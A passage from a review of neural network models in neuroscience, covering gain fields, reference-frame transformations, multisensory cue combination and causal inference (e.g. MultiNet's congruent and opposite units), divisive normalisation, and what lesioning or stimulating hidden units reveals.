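- In network II, it went to the output units and reached the hidden units only through feedback from the outputs, one time step later.

Both networks learned the task, and their outputs looked identical. To compare the hidden units, Brozović and colleagues measured each unit's response to cues in steps of 5° around the circle, once for each rule. They slid the curve for each rotation along the curve for 0° and took the displacement with the highest correlation as the unit's shift. They excluded units that hardly responded or were saturated. A unit tied to the cue should have a shift of zero, and one tied to the movement should shift by the full rotation. The table gives the size of the mean shift, with the standard deviation across units in brackets.

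| Rotation | Network I | Network II |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 4.1° (29.0°) | 42.1° (21.9°) |
| 90° | 0.3° (42.2°) | 60.0° (51.1°) |
| 180° | 0.9° (21.3°) | 173.6° (73.8°) |

In network I, the rule mostly changed the size and width of the tuning curve and left the preferred cue in place. In network II, the preferred cue shifted most of the way with the movement direction, and the rule also changed the gain. The spreads are large, so a mean shift near zero can include units that shift in opposite directions. A mean of 60° could come from units that all shift two-thirds of the way, or from a mix of units that shift fully and units that hardly shift.

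The hidden units in network II first responded briefly to the cue, then to the direction of the movement. After the cue disappeared, feedback from the outputs, which carried the chosen movement, dominated the hidden layer. An experimenter would therefore have found different tuning at the third step than at the eighth.

Networks I and II differ in where the context signal enters and in whether the outputs feed back. To separate the effects of these differences, Brozović and colleagues trained a third network with the context input of network I and the feedback of network II. They conclude that the context signal need not come from the same source as the feedback. They suggest that strong feedback, from within the parietal lobe or from the frontal lobe, might explain why so many parietal neurons represent the upcoming movement during such tasks.

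The comparison is valuable because it holds the task and the outputs fixed, so the difference between gain and shift in the hidden tuning came from the wiring. That difference could not have been predicted from the task alone.

### Learning without a supplied answer

Every network so far was trained with a signal that gave the correct output, or at least the size of the network's error. One way to avoid needing such a signal is to use the input as the target. Zipser trained networks to copy a spot of light from a 10 × 10 input array to an identical output array through one to nine hidden units. With two hidden units, the network had to compress the image, and the units came to encode the spot's position along two perpendicular axes.

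When Zipser repeated the training from other random weights, he found the same pair of response patterns rotated to a different angle. Nothing in the task favoured one pair of axes over another, so each unit's preferred direction depended on the initial weights. He then presented the trained networks with a bar at different orientations. The hidden units were strongly tuned to orientation, although they had been trained only on round spots. An experimenter who tested them with bars, as physiologists test neurons in the visual cortex, could easily have mistaken them for orientation detectors.

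Input statistics can also change the tuning. In a version with two retinas, the hidden units responded to both eyes. When Zipser replaced the small differences that depth caused between the two images with large random ones, the hidden units became monocular, because the images no longer had much in common for a shared unit to encode.

Self-organising models have no target output at all. Navarro, Mender and colleagues study one that converts eye-centred signals into head-centred ones with a trace learning rule. In its usual form, such a rule strengthens a connection when its input is active at the same time as a running average of the receiving unit's activity:

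$$\Delta w_{ij}=\alpha\,\bar y_i(t)\,x_j(t),\qquad \bar y_i(t)=(1-\eta)\,y_i(t)+\eta\,\bar y_i(t-1)$$

Here $x_j$ is the input's activity, $y_i$ is the receiving unit's activity, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\eta$ sets how long past activity affects the average. If the eyes move while an object stays still relative to the head, different combinations of retinal and eye position arrive in quick succession. The average is still high from the first combination when the next arrives, so the same unit becomes connected to all of them without a teaching signal.

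In this kind of model, the inputs have gain fields and learning produces the head-centred responses. It therefore addresses a different question from Zipser and Andersen's network. The earlier version of the model reliably developed head-centred output neurons, but only under limited conditions, according to Navarro and colleagues. It failed when the visual inputs had gain that rose or fell steadily with eye position.

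An example shows why this might be difficult. An input has a receptive field 10° to the right on the retina. If its gain peaks sharply when the eyes point 10° right, it is active only for targets about 20° to the right of the head, and a rule based on association can connect it to that one place. If its gain keeps rising as the eyes turn right, it is active for targets anywhere from about 10° right outwards, and the rule connects it to many places. A network trained on errors can remove the ambiguity with negative weights, but the trace rule above only strengthens connections. This failure is important because steadily sloping gain fields are common in area 7a.

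### From the network to the brain

Blohm and Crawford (2009) write that if units in a network trained to convert between frames have gain fields, gain fields in the brain might serve the same conversion. This inference made Zipser and Andersen's network famous. Blohm and Crawford also write that the network developed these fields as its designers had predicted, but Zipser recalls that the result surprised him. His version should lower one's confidence a little, because a match noticed afterwards is easier to find than one that was predicted. This objection does not apply to the later prediction about head position.

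Another difficulty is that the network's outputs had no known counterpart in area 7a. Andersen and Zipser suggest that matching neurons might exist in another area, or that no single neuron needs to match the outputs because the result appears only when the eye or hand reaches the target. The second explanation makes the model hard to refute by recording from neurons, since failing to find such neurons is compatible with it.

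Gain fields could also have other uses, since neurons with sloping gain fields carry information about eye position, which an animal might need for purposes other than locating a target. Gain also appears whenever a sigmoid unit adds a visual signal to a postural one, so an area might have gain fields simply because both signals arrive there.

The trained networks show that planar gain fields can arise without being designed and without a detailed model of cortical physiology. It is sufficient to train units that add and saturate to compute a sum from inputs like those in area 7a, and two different learning rules produce the same result. Finding gain fields in a brain does not show that it computes this sum, because a neuron could have the same tuning curve in a brain that was solving a different problem.

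## Networks trained to combine two senses

Retinal position and eye position should always be added together, but a visual signal and a signal from another sense may come from different events. Averaging the two signals gives a better estimate than either alone if they have the same cause, but describes neither event if they don't. For example, when someone in a stationary train watches the next train pull away, their eyes register motion but their vestibular system (the balance organs of the inner ear) doesn't, and they may briefly feel that their own train is moving.

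### Weighting by reliability

Suppose an animal estimates its heading from vision as $\hat s_V$, with error variance $\sigma_V^2$, and from the vestibular system as $\hat s_B$, with variance $\sigma_B^2$. If the two errors are independent and the cause is shared, the best estimate is

$$\hat s = w_V\hat s_V+w_B\hat s_B,\qquad w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_B^2},\qquad w_B=1-w_V$$

and its variance is

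$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

For example, suppose vision indicates 10° to the right with a standard deviation of 2°, and the vestibular system indicates 4° to the right with a standard deviation of 4°. The visual estimate has a quarter of the variance of the vestibular one, so the weights are 0.8 for vision and 0.2 for the vestibular system. The combined estimate is 8.8° to the right, with a standard deviation of 1.8°, which is smaller than that of either sense alone. According to *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, Ernst and Banks found in 2002 that adults combine cues in this statistically optimal way.

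The formula takes a common cause for granted. Causal inference models drop this assumption and calculate the probability of a common cause from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{same}\mid \hat s_V,\hat s_B)=\frac{P(\hat s_V,\hat s_B\mid \text{same})\,P(\text{same})}{P(\hat s_V,\hat s_B)}$$

They can then average the combined estimate with the estimate from one sense alone, weighting the first by the probability of a common cause and the second by the probability of separate causes. The table uses the standard deviations above and a vestibular estimate of 0°. It assumes that common and separate causes are equally likely beforehand, and that with separate causes all differences between −90° and 90° are equally likely.

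| Visual estimate | Probability of a common cause | Self-motion estimate if always averaged | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 87% | 4.8° | 4.2° |
| 10° | 57% | 8.0° | 4.5° |
| 15° | 5% | 12.0° | 0.7° |

As the conflict between vision and the other sense grows, vision shifts the combined estimate further at first, but the shift almost disappears when the conflict is large. A rule that always averages the two senses would not produce this reversal.

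### A network for self-motion and scene motion

The macaque areas MSTd and VIP contain about equal numbers of congruent neurons, which prefer the same heading in both senses, and opposite neurons, which prefer opposite headings. Congruent neurons seem suited to averaging, and their activity predicts the animal's choices when it has to combine the cues. The activity of opposite neurons does not, so their purpose was unclear. To investigate it, Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, trained a network on a task that involves both combining and separating the two senses.

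Their network, MultiNet, has two input streams, with layers named after brain areas:

- **Visual stream.** The input is six frames of a 64 × 64 pixel patch from a photograph of an outdoor scene. The patch moves at up to 4 pixels per frame horizontally, vertically, in depth and in rotation. A layer of 64 filters ("V1") scans the frames, and 64 further units ("MT") summarise the filters' output.
- **Vestibular stream.** For each of the four kinds of motion, 32 inputs carry a hill of activity centred on the velocity. The width of the hill varies at random, and the modellers added noise to every input. Twelve units ("PIVC") receive these signals.

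The two streams first combine in a layer of 64 units ("MSTd"). Every unit up to this point is a ReLU. The MSTd layer feeds 12 outputs, three for each kind of motion. In each set of three, one output estimates self-motion, and its target is the average of the visual and vestibular velocities. Another estimates the motion of the scene, and its target is the difference between those velocities. The third estimates whether the two signals have the same cause.

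Rideaux and colleagues generated 64,000 combinations of visual and vestibular input, trained the network on 48,000 of them and kept 16,000 for testing. They labelled a combination "same cause" if its two velocities differed by less than the median difference, about 2.3 pixels per frame. After 50 passes through the training set, the network's velocity estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with the correct values, and about 85% of its same-cause classifications were correct, compared with 50% by chance.

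The labels simplify the problem. If the visual velocity is 3 and the vestibular velocity is 1, the targets are a self-motion of 2, a scene motion of 2 and "same cause". If the vestibular velocity is −1, the targets are a self-motion of 1, a scene motion of 4 and "different causes". The vestibular signal alone should determine self-motion in the second case, giving −1, but the training target is still the average. Two velocities drawn independently and uniformly between −4 and 4 would also have a median difference of 2.3, so the pairs probably had no shared source, and "same cause" meant only that two unrelated velocities happened to be close.

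### Congruent and opposite units

To measure each MSTd unit's heading tuning, the modellers presented one sense at a time, with the other sense's inputs at zero, in ten directions around the circle. They fitted a sine wave to each tuning curve and took its peak as the preferred heading. Among the more strongly tuned half of the units, the difference between the visual and vestibular preferences clustered around 0° and 180°. Recordings from macaque MSTd have a similar distribution. The two clusters appeared early in training and stayed stable. They also appeared in a network trained on an even spread of headings and speeds.

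The units also resembled neurons in how well they distinguished headings. Rideaux and colleagues computed an index for each unit by multiplying two correlations between its response and heading, one measured with vision alone and the other with the vestibular sense alone. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.8, for instance, give an index of −0.72, which marks an opposite unit. When both senses indicated the same heading, congruent units detected small changes in heading about as finely as the variance formula predicts. Opposite units were much worse, because the two inputs partly cancelled. Gu and colleagues had found the same difference in macaque neurons in 2008.

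Another test created a small conflict by offsetting the visual and vestibular headings by 9° in opposite directions. The network's self-motion estimates moved towards the more reliable cue, and they moved towards the vestibular heading when the visual motion was made less coherent. Monkeys had behaved similarly with offsets of 4°.

Would any network trained on this task develop the two groups? The average and the difference alone do not require them. A layer with separate visual and vestibular units contains both velocities, and an output can add or subtract them. The verdict is harder, because it depends on the size of the difference regardless of its sign. If $v$ is the visual velocity and $b$ the vestibular one, two ReLU units can supply this size:

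$$|v-b|=\text{ReLU}(v-b)+\text{ReLU}(b-v)$$

Each unit responds more to one direction of visual motion and to the opposite direction of vestibular motion, so both are opposite units. Training a network to give the verdict therefore clearly favors opposite units. Congruent units are convenient for computing the average but have no comparable role in computing the verdict.

### Silencing each group

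In MultiNet, congruent units were more active when the senses agreed, and opposite units were more active when they disagreed. On average, congruent units' connections to the verdict favoured "same cause", while those of opposite units favoured "different causes". Congruent units also had the stronger connections to the self-motion outputs, and opposite units had the stronger connections to the scene-motion outputs.

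Rideaux and colleagues then lesioned the network to test each group's role, setting the activity of all other units to zero and recording the network's velocity estimates for 961 combinations of visual and vestibular velocity. With only the opposite units active, the self-motion estimates still varied with the inputs in roughly the right way, but they were much too small. The same happened to the scene-motion estimates with only the congruent units active, so each group can partly support the estimate that relies mainly on the other.

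One explanation would be that many congruent units have slightly different preferences in the two senses and so act a little like opposite units. The data were against this: congruent units with larger differences had slightly less influence on scene motion ($r=-0.19$). A better predictor was how unequally a unit responds to the two senses. The more unequal the sensitivity, the larger a congruent unit's weight on scene motion ($r=0.54$) and an opposite unit's weight on self-motion ($r=0.39$). A simple unit that weights vision twice as heavily as the vestibular sense shows why:

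$$2v+b=1.5\,(v+b)+0.5\,(v-b)$$

Its tuning is congruent, but a quarter of the combined weight on the right is on the difference.

The lesion experiments tested only the effects on the velocity estimates, so the evidence that the balance between the two groups determines the network's causal judgment comes from activity and connection weights. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* says the lesions demonstrate a role for both groups in causal inference, which is a broader claim than they support.

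Other models produce the same unit types in other ways. *Complementary congruent and opposite neurons achieve concurrent multisensory integration and segregation* describes a network that was built rather than trained, in which congruent neurons combine the cues and opposite neurons compute the disparity between them. In *Unveiling Dynamic System Strategies for Multisensory Processing*, the network organises itself, and a unit's type depends on the relative strengths of its visual and vestibular inputs. Finding both types in a brain or a network is therefore not enough to tell which of these processes produced them.

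### What the network leaves out

Rideaux and colleagues write that the differences between biological and artificial networks "far outweigh their similarities". MultiNet covers a small part of one sensory pathway and performs one task. It has no meaningful limit on energy, and its units are far simpler than neurons. The whole visual field moved together in training, so the network never had to distinguish an object's motion from self-motion. Rideaux and colleagues suggest that the network's solution might be general, because the vestibular input is so abstract, but acknowledge that other pairs of senses would have to be tested.

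*Causal inference and the evolution of opposite neurons*, a commentary by Badde, Hong and Landy, calls the result a convincing solution to the puzzle of the two neuron types but raises several problems. It isn't clear why the network weighted the cues by reliability, since the self-motion target was always a 50–50 average. The weighting may have come from training on several tasks at once or from the network's design.

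The most serious objection concerns large conflicts. In people, one sense influences the other less when the signals are far apart, as in the table of blended estimates. According to Badde and colleagues, MultiNet cannot reproduce this because signals only travel forwards and the verdict and the velocity estimates are separate outputs, so the verdict cannot affect the estimates. The training target alone would cause the same failure, since the correct self-motion was the average however large the conflict. A feedforward network trained on the blended estimate could in principle learn it, because the estimate is a function of the network's inputs.

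MultiNet does reproduce a related effect. Rideaux and colleagues held the vestibular velocity at zero, added noise to the vestibular input, and set the visual velocity at the boundary between the two verdicts. The self-motion estimate was closer to the visual velocity on trials where the verdict was "same cause". People show a similar bias, which some researchers attribute to the verdict changing the estimate. In MultiNet, the bias comes from the noise and can't come from the verdict. When noise moved the vestibular signal towards the visual one, it made a "same cause" verdict more likely and also moved the estimate towards the visual velocity. Badde and colleagues agree that noise in one sense produces this bias automatically, so the bias is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

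Rideaux and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two explanations. Repeated exposure could make people more willing to attribute the signals to one event without changing the signals. The estimates should then become more biased if this judgment influences them, but stay the same if the judgment and the estimates both depend on the same underlying activity.

Badde and colleagues also point out that the prior probability of a common cause changes with context in people, whereas MultiNet would have to store it in fixed weights. They see the network as the first of two stages, the second of which blends the estimates. Brain imaging fits this kind of sequence. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reviews work by Rohe and Noppeney in which early sensory areas mostly reflected single-sense estimates, posterior parietal areas reflected reliability-weighted averages,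 and areas further forward in the parietal cortex reflected the final estimate. In electrical recordings, these steps occurred in the same order.

Rideaux and colleagues trained five networks with the same design and targets, so the emergence of congruent and opposite units in them is not enough to suggest that these units are the optimal solution. Badde and colleagues treat it as a sign of this in their commentary, though they also mention a network that performs causal inference without such units. In that network, described in *Recurrent network for multisensory integration*, nearby multisensory units excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another. It merged a sound and a light about 70% of the time when they were 5° apart, and reported two positions when they were far apart.

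### Division or addition

Researchers have long asked what kind of circuit produces several well-known response patterns in multisensory neurons. One is inverse effectiveness, in which combining two weak stimuli boosts the response proportionally more than combining two strong ones. Another is that a stimulus far from the centre of a neuron's receptive field can reduce the neuron's response to a well-placed stimulus in another sense.

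Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, explain both patterns with divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a whole population divides each neuron's response. The neuron first forms a weighted sum of its two inputs:

$$E=d_1I_1+d_2I_2$$

It then raises the sum to a power $n$ and divides by the average over the $N$ neurons in the population:

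$$R=\frac{E^n}{\alpha^n+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}E_j^n}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strong the input must be before the division matters. The weights $d_1$ and $d_2$ are fixed for each neuron but differ between neurons.

For a simple case, let $n=2$ and $\alpha=10$, and suppose that the population average equals the tested neuron's own $E^2$.

| Input from each sense | Response to one sense | Response to both | Ratio of the response to both to the sum of the single responses |
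|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

With weak inputs, the denominator is almost constant, so doubling $E$ multiplies the response by $2^n$ and the ratio is close to $2^{n-1}$. With strong inputs, the denominator grows almost as much as the numerator, so the response hardly grows. When $n=1$, weak inputs add linearly, but the ratio still falls as the inputs get stronger, so inverse effectiveness does not require supra-additive responses.

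The model also predicts that a stimulus that excites a neuron on its own can reduce the neuron's response to a more effective stimulus. Suppose that $\alpha=1$, a light contributes 10 to $E$, and an off-centre sound contributes 3. The sound drives other neurons strongly, so the population average is 100 for either stimulus alone and about 200 for both. The responses are then 0.99 to the light, 0.09 to the sound and 0.84 to both. Ohshiro and colleagues regarded this cross-modal suppression as the signature of normalisation because the alternative models they simulated did not produce it.

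With suitable parameters, the model matched recordings from the cat's superior colliculus, where responses to weak combined stimuli exceeded the sum of the responses to each stimulus alone, and responses to stronger ones were about equal to it. It also reproduced much of the spread of visual and tactile responses in VIP. The evidence for suppression by an off-centre stimulus was weaker. It came from two cat neurons, with parameters fitted by hand and no record of whether the off-centre stimulus excited the neuron by itself. *A neural signature of divisive normalization at the level of multisensory integration* (2017), by the same three researchers, reported evidence for the mechanism in primate cortex.

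Trained networks suggest that explicit division may be unnecessary. In *Beyond Divisive Normalization*, Farahmandi, Abedi Khoozani and Blohm (2025) trained a multilayer feedforward network to combine senses that use different reference frames, with the mathematically derived Bayesian estimate as the target. The network approximated that estimate, showed all the established response patterns and behaved much like neurons in VIP. Its units were purely additive, and its connections lacked the regular structure that explicit normalisation needs. Farahmandi and colleagues also argue that earlier models cannot scale to realistic problems because, like basis functions, they suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

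"Additive" here describes only how a unit combines its inputs. A sigmoid unit of this kind can respond more strongly than the sum of its responses to each sense alone when stimuli are weak, and less strongly when they are strong, as in the earlier example with a bias of −4. Inverse effectiveness alone therefore cannot show that a circuit performs division.

Cross-modal suppression is somewhat more informative. If a unit adds its inputs and its output only rises with the total, a stimulus that excites the unit by itself cannot reduce its response to another stimulus. Suppression by such a stimulus therefore rules out a single additive stage of this kind, but two additive stages can produce it without any division. Suppose an output unit receives 10 from a light and 3 from a sound. A second unit receives the same signals, has a threshold of 10 and inhibits the output unit by twice its own activity.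 Either stimulus alone leaves the second unit silent, so the output is 10 for the light and 3 for the sound. Both together raise the second unit's activity to 3, so the output is 13 minus 6, or 7, which is less than the response to the light alone.

*Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* likewise reports that trained feedforward networks can show both inverse effectiveness and cross-modal suppression, as can some hand-built models with feedback between areas. Both patterns can rule out units that are linear from input to output, and suppression can also rule out units that sum their inputs and then apply a single increasing nonlinearity. The patterns cannot distinguish a normalising population from several layers of excitation and inhibition. Distinguishing them would require evidence about the connections, or an experiment that changes the activity of the supposed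 normalising population without changing the neuron's own inputs.

The two accounts may also be compatible. A network of additive units could approximate division even if no single unit divides. Normalisation would then describe the computation correctly but not the mechanism. Strong normalisation also has the drawback of removing the weaker of two peaks. According to *Recurrent network for multisensory integration*, this is partly why an earlier model by Deneve and colleagues always merged widely separated sights and sounds into one.

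### When the combination must be nonlinear

If a task only requires adding the signals from two senses, a network may not need units that respond to both. Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, tested this with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Two input channels signalled left, right or neither at each time step, and the network had to report the overall direction. One design had a multisensory layer between the channels and the outputs. In two others, the channels met only at the outputs, which added them linearly. One of these two had extra layers to match the depth of the multisensory design.

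In the standard task, where both channels favour the correct direction independently, the design with a multisensory layer reached 93.4% accuracy, and the other two reached 93.9% and 93.0%. All three accumulated evidence equally fast. The multisensory layer made no difference because adding up all the evidence is the best strategy in this task.

Ghosh and colleagues then arranged the signals so that only coincidences were informative. Each channel alone signalled left and right equally often, but on some time steps both channels signalled the correct direction together. The network with a multisensory layer was 96.0% accurate, while the other two designs performed at chance (50.4%). A linear sum gives two simultaneous signals the same weight as two separate ones, so it cannot use the coincidence.

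A more natural version had a predator look and listen for prey that emits signals only some of the time. If $x$ is the number of channels that indicate a given direction at one moment, the evidence for that direction is, up to a constant,

$$\log\!\left(1+b\,e^{cx}\right)$$

where $b$ and $c$ depend on how often the prey signals and how reliable the signals are. This function, the softplus, is nearly flat at first and then rises almost linearly. Take $b=0.1$ and $c=3$ for illustration. Two signals at different times provide 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, while two signals at the same moment, followed by a silent one, provide 3.72 + 0.10 = 3.82. When signals are rare, one channel's signal is probably noise, but two together probably come from the prey. When the prey signals all the time, the best function becomes a straight line. This may be why earlier experiments, which used a steady stream of evidence,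 favoured linear models.

For many settings of the two-channel predator task, nonlinear combination improved accuracy only slightly. Ghosh and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of parameters at random and discarded those that made the task trivial or too hard. Across the remaining 2,836, the median improvement was 0.73 percentage points and the largest was 13.7. The improvement rose to about 30 points when the task had more channels, more directions and rare signals. The exact nonlinear function did not matter, since ReLU, sigmoid and softplus units performed equally well.

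The study also tested whether a unit's additivity predicts its importance. Ghosh and colleagues ranked the multisensory units by additivity and silenced them starting from either end. Silencing the units with the lowest additivity harmed performance most when signals were frequent, while silencing those with the highest harmed it most when signals were rare. Units with strong inputs or a long membrane time constant, which lets them accumulate signals, were important in both cases. Units with a short time constant, which respond best to coincidences, were important only when signals were rare. Additivity depends on these properties and on the strength of the stimulus, so Ghosh and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for properties that are harder to measure in a neuron.

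The paper lists four limitations. Most tasks used discrete signals and trials of fixed length, the networks were small, and the channels were equally reliable. All the signals in a trial also had one underlying cause, so the results do not cover the problem MultiNet addressed.

### Learning from the sensory signals alone

The networks of Rideaux, Farahmandi and Ghosh all learned from correct answers. An animal rarely gets the correct position of its hand as a number, so in *Learning Multisensory Integration and Coordinate Transformation via Density Estimation*, Makin, Fellows and Sabes trained their hand-position network, discussed earlier, without correct answers. Its 1,800 input units form two 30 × 30 maps, one for sight and one for the felt joint angles, and its 900 binary hidden units connect to both.

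This kind of network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, learns to reproduce its input. Each training step has four parts:

1. A hand position produces noisy spike counts $r_i$ in the two input maps.
2. These counts determine the probability that each hidden unit turns on, giving a pattern $h_j$.
3. The hidden pattern generates a reconstruction of the inputs, $r'_i$, which in turn produces a second hidden pattern, $h'_j$.
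4. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the two rounds:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\varepsilon\,(r_ih_j-r'_ih'_j)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The rule, called contrastive divergence, uses only the activity of the two units that the weight connects. As in Zipser's copying network, the hidden layer is smaller than the input and has to compress it. The position of the hand explains what the two maps have in common, so encoding that position is an efficient way to reproduce both.

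After training the network, Makin and colleagues estimated the hand's position from 15 samples of hidden activity. This estimate nearly matched the best possible one from both senses, with clear errors only at the edges of the joints' range. The hidden layer also has to preserve how reliable each sense is, because a later stage would need this to weight the combined estimate against other information. In this model, the total spike count in each map represents each sense's reliability, and a readout of the hidden units explained more than 82% of the variation in these counts. The hidden layer lost about 0.9% to 1.2% of the information about position.

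Adding hidden units beyond 900 did not improve accuracy at this number of samples. Using 4,500 units and removing noise from the hidden activity cut the remaining shortfall from the best estimate by about half, so roughly half of it came from noise and the rest from the network and learning rule. Networks trained with the same method also learned when not to combine the senses. A network can therefore learn near-optimal integration without being given correct answers, although the modellers chose inputs whose reliability was easy to read from their spike counts.

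### Varied tuning in recurrent networks

Feedforward networks have no memory, which is a disadvantage when signals arrive in bursts. In *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time*, Anil, Goodman and Ghosh (2025) kept the number of useful signals per trial constant but varied whether they came in many short bursts or a few long sequences. Recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back to one another, did significantly better because they could use earlier signals to recognise a burst.

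In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on the same multisensory decision task, each from different random initial weights. Some units responded to the sensory signals, some to the network's choice and some to a mixture. The networks differed widely in accuracy and bias, and the accurate ones had relatively few choice-selective units. External signals could also shift a trained network from one strategy to another. Wierda and colleagues suggest this may explain why mice sometimes change strategy within a session.

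## What stimulating or removing units reveals

A unit's tuning curve leaves out its outgoing connections, which determine how its response affects the rest of the network. If hidden unit $j$ gives the response $h_j(x)$ to an input $x$, and connects to a linear output $k$ with weight $w_{kj}$, it contributes

$$c_{kj}(x)=w_{kj}\,h_j(x)$$

to that output. Tuning experiments measure only $h_j$. Two units can have identical tuning curves and push the output in opposite directions because one has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −2.

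*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) called a neuron's connections to later stages its projective field. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex neurons that physiologists commonly take to be edge or bar detectors. Nobody had associated such neurons with shading, so the receptive fields alone would have wrongly suggested that the network's units served to detect edges or bars.

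A single receptive field can respond both to bars and to surfaces with curved shading. Suppose a unit takes the brightness of a central strip and subtracts the average brightness of the two strips beside it. A thin bright bar with brightness 0, 8 and 0 across the three strips gives a response of 8. A smooth surface with brightness 5, 8 and 5 gives 3, while a steady gradient of 5, 6 and 7 gives 0. Whether the bars or the shading matter to the network depends on the outputs that the unit drives. Tuning curves could be similarly misleading in Zipser's copying network, whose hidden units were tuned to the orientation of bars even though it was trained only on round spots.

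An experimenter can measure a projective field by adding a little activity to one unit and recording how the outputs change. For a linear output, the change per unit of added activity is just $w_{kj}$. If the output $o_k$ passes through a sigmoid, it is

$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial h_j}=w_{kj}\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

With a weight of 2, this comes to 0.5 when the output is 0.5 but only 0.095 when the output is 0.95. The effect of stimulation therefore depends on the activity of the rest of the network. Silencing the unit instead changes a linear output by $-w_{kj}h_j(x)$, which depends on both the tuning curve and the outgoing weight.

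### Three tests of a reaching network

Blohm, Keith and Crawford (2009), in *Decoding the Cortical Transformations for Visually Guided Reaching in 3D Space*, applied several tests that physiologists use to every unit of one trained network. The four-layer network received the visual positions of the hand and a target, and the orientation of the eyes and head, and learned to produce the reach needed to bring the hand to the target. *Simulating the Cortical 3D Visuomotor Transformation of Reach Depth* describes a later network of the same general design, in which the first layer holds the visual, eye, head and vergence signals, the third encodes the movement in a population of units, and the fourth reads it out of that population.

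Reaching in three dimensions needs more than the sums in earlier examples. When the head tilts, "right" in the visual image is no longer "right" for the shoulder, so the network has to rotate the path from hand to target by an amount that depends on the posture. According to *Neural Mechanisms for Reference Frame Transformations*, a York University teaching page on this family of networks, the network still needs eye and head signals after subtracting the hand's visual position from the target's, although many researchers assumed that it didn't.

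Training gave the middle layers gain fields and receptive fields that shifted with posture. Blohm, Keith and Crawford then ran three simulated experiments on each unit:

1. **Receptive-field mapping.** Map the unit's field with the eyes and head in several orientations, and find the frame in which the fields line up.
2. **Motor-field mapping.** Plot the same unit's activity against the reaches that the network produces, and find the frame in which that relation is most consistent.
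3. **Simulated microstimulation.** Raise the unit's activity artificially and record how the reach changes. In an animal, the experimenter does this with a small electric current.

The first test requires moving the head as well as the eyes. *Spatiotemporal transformations for gaze control* points out that the classic version, with the head held still and the eyes at a few set positions, cannot distinguish a head-centred frame from a body-centred one, because the head and body stay aligned.

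The tests gave different reference frames for the same units in both middle layers. According to York University's summary, receptive-field mapping gave the frame of the input, here the direction of gaze, even for some units late in the network. Microstimulation gave the frame of the output, which for reaching is centred on the shoulder. The correlation between activity and movement gave a frame between the two. Most units at intermediate levels had all three properties at once. The university calls this a simplification, since many units fitted best with a frame somewhere between the input's and the output's.

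### Why the answers differ

A miniature version of the problem has an exact solution. Let $(v_x,v_y)$ be the rightward and upward distance from hand to target in the visual image, and let the head tilt by an angle $\theta$, so that "right" in the image points $\theta$ above "right" for the body. The required movement relative to the body is

$$m_x=v_x\cos\theta-v_y\sin\theta,\qquad m_y=v_x\sin\theta+v_y\cos\theta$$

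Four gain-modulated units, one for each product, are enough to compute the hand's movement. One of them, $U=v_x\sin\theta$, feeds the upward component $m_y$ with a weight of 1. If the target is 10 cm to the right in the image and the head tilts by 30°, the hand has to move 8.7 cm right and 5 cm up, and $U$ supplies all of the upward part.

| Test of $U$ | Preferred or evoked direction | What happens when the head tilts further |
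|---|---|---|
| Receptive-field mapping | Right in the image | The direction stays fixed relative to the eyes |
| Motor-field mapping, pooled over tilts of 0°, 30° and 60° | Right and 49° upwards, relative to the body | The pooled direction depends on which tilts the experimenter includes |
| Stimulation | Straight up, relative to the body | The direction stays fixed relative to the body |

All three results are valid. Mapping the receptive field varies $v_x$ and $v_y$, so it shows how the unit responds to visual input. Stimulation bypasses the inputs and acts through the outgoing weight, which drives the arm in a fixed direction. The motor field combines the two, because activity and movement on any trial both depend on the image and the posture. When the head is upright, the visual and bodily directions coincide, so the frames no longer differ. Researchers at York University make the same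 point about networks in general: the measures should agree only when input and output share a frame, in which case there is no transformation to perform.

Each unit therefore takes input in one reference frame and produces output in another. Blohm, Keith and Crawford found fixed input-output relations of this kind within individual units, and concluded that the population combines many such local conversions, weighted by posture, into the complete one. In the example, $U$ always converts "right in the image" into "up for the body", and the gain $\sin\theta$ scales that conversion to the amount the current tilt requires. The gain depends on tilt, although the unit is tuned to left and right. Similarly, the eye-position gain fields in the trained 3-D networks had to vary at least partly along directions perpendicular to the unit's visual tuning.

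A layer's position does not determine how its units will be tuned either. *Integration of allocentric and egocentric visual information in a convolutional/multilayer perceptron network* describes a gaze-shift network whose output units resemble neurons in the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps to direct the eyes. The network's design gave these units open-ended response fields, but their gaze-centred coding emerged in training. When the scene contained a landmark, some of them tracked its position relative to the eye. Units could contribute to a correct gaze shift in many ways, so even those in the last layer did not all encode the shift itself.

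This account explains why recording from a brain area and stimulating it might seem to give conflicting results, but the evidence that brains work this way is limited. According to York University, the theoretical properties are consistent with known physiology, but the detailed predictions remain largely untested because most studies use linear two-dimensional models and most laboratories lack the equipment for three-dimensional ones.

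### Reading the movements that stimulation evokes

Goodman and Andersen (1989), in *Microstimulation of a Neural-Network Model for Visually Guided Saccades*, had already stimulated hidden units in a simpler network that located targets for eye movements as Zipser and Andersen's did. The evoked saccades depended on the eyes' starting position and resembled those that physiologists had evoked from the parietal cortex. This adds a second kind of evidence for the model, because stimulation tests how hidden units affect the network's output, whereas matching receptive fields and gain fields tests how they respond to its input.

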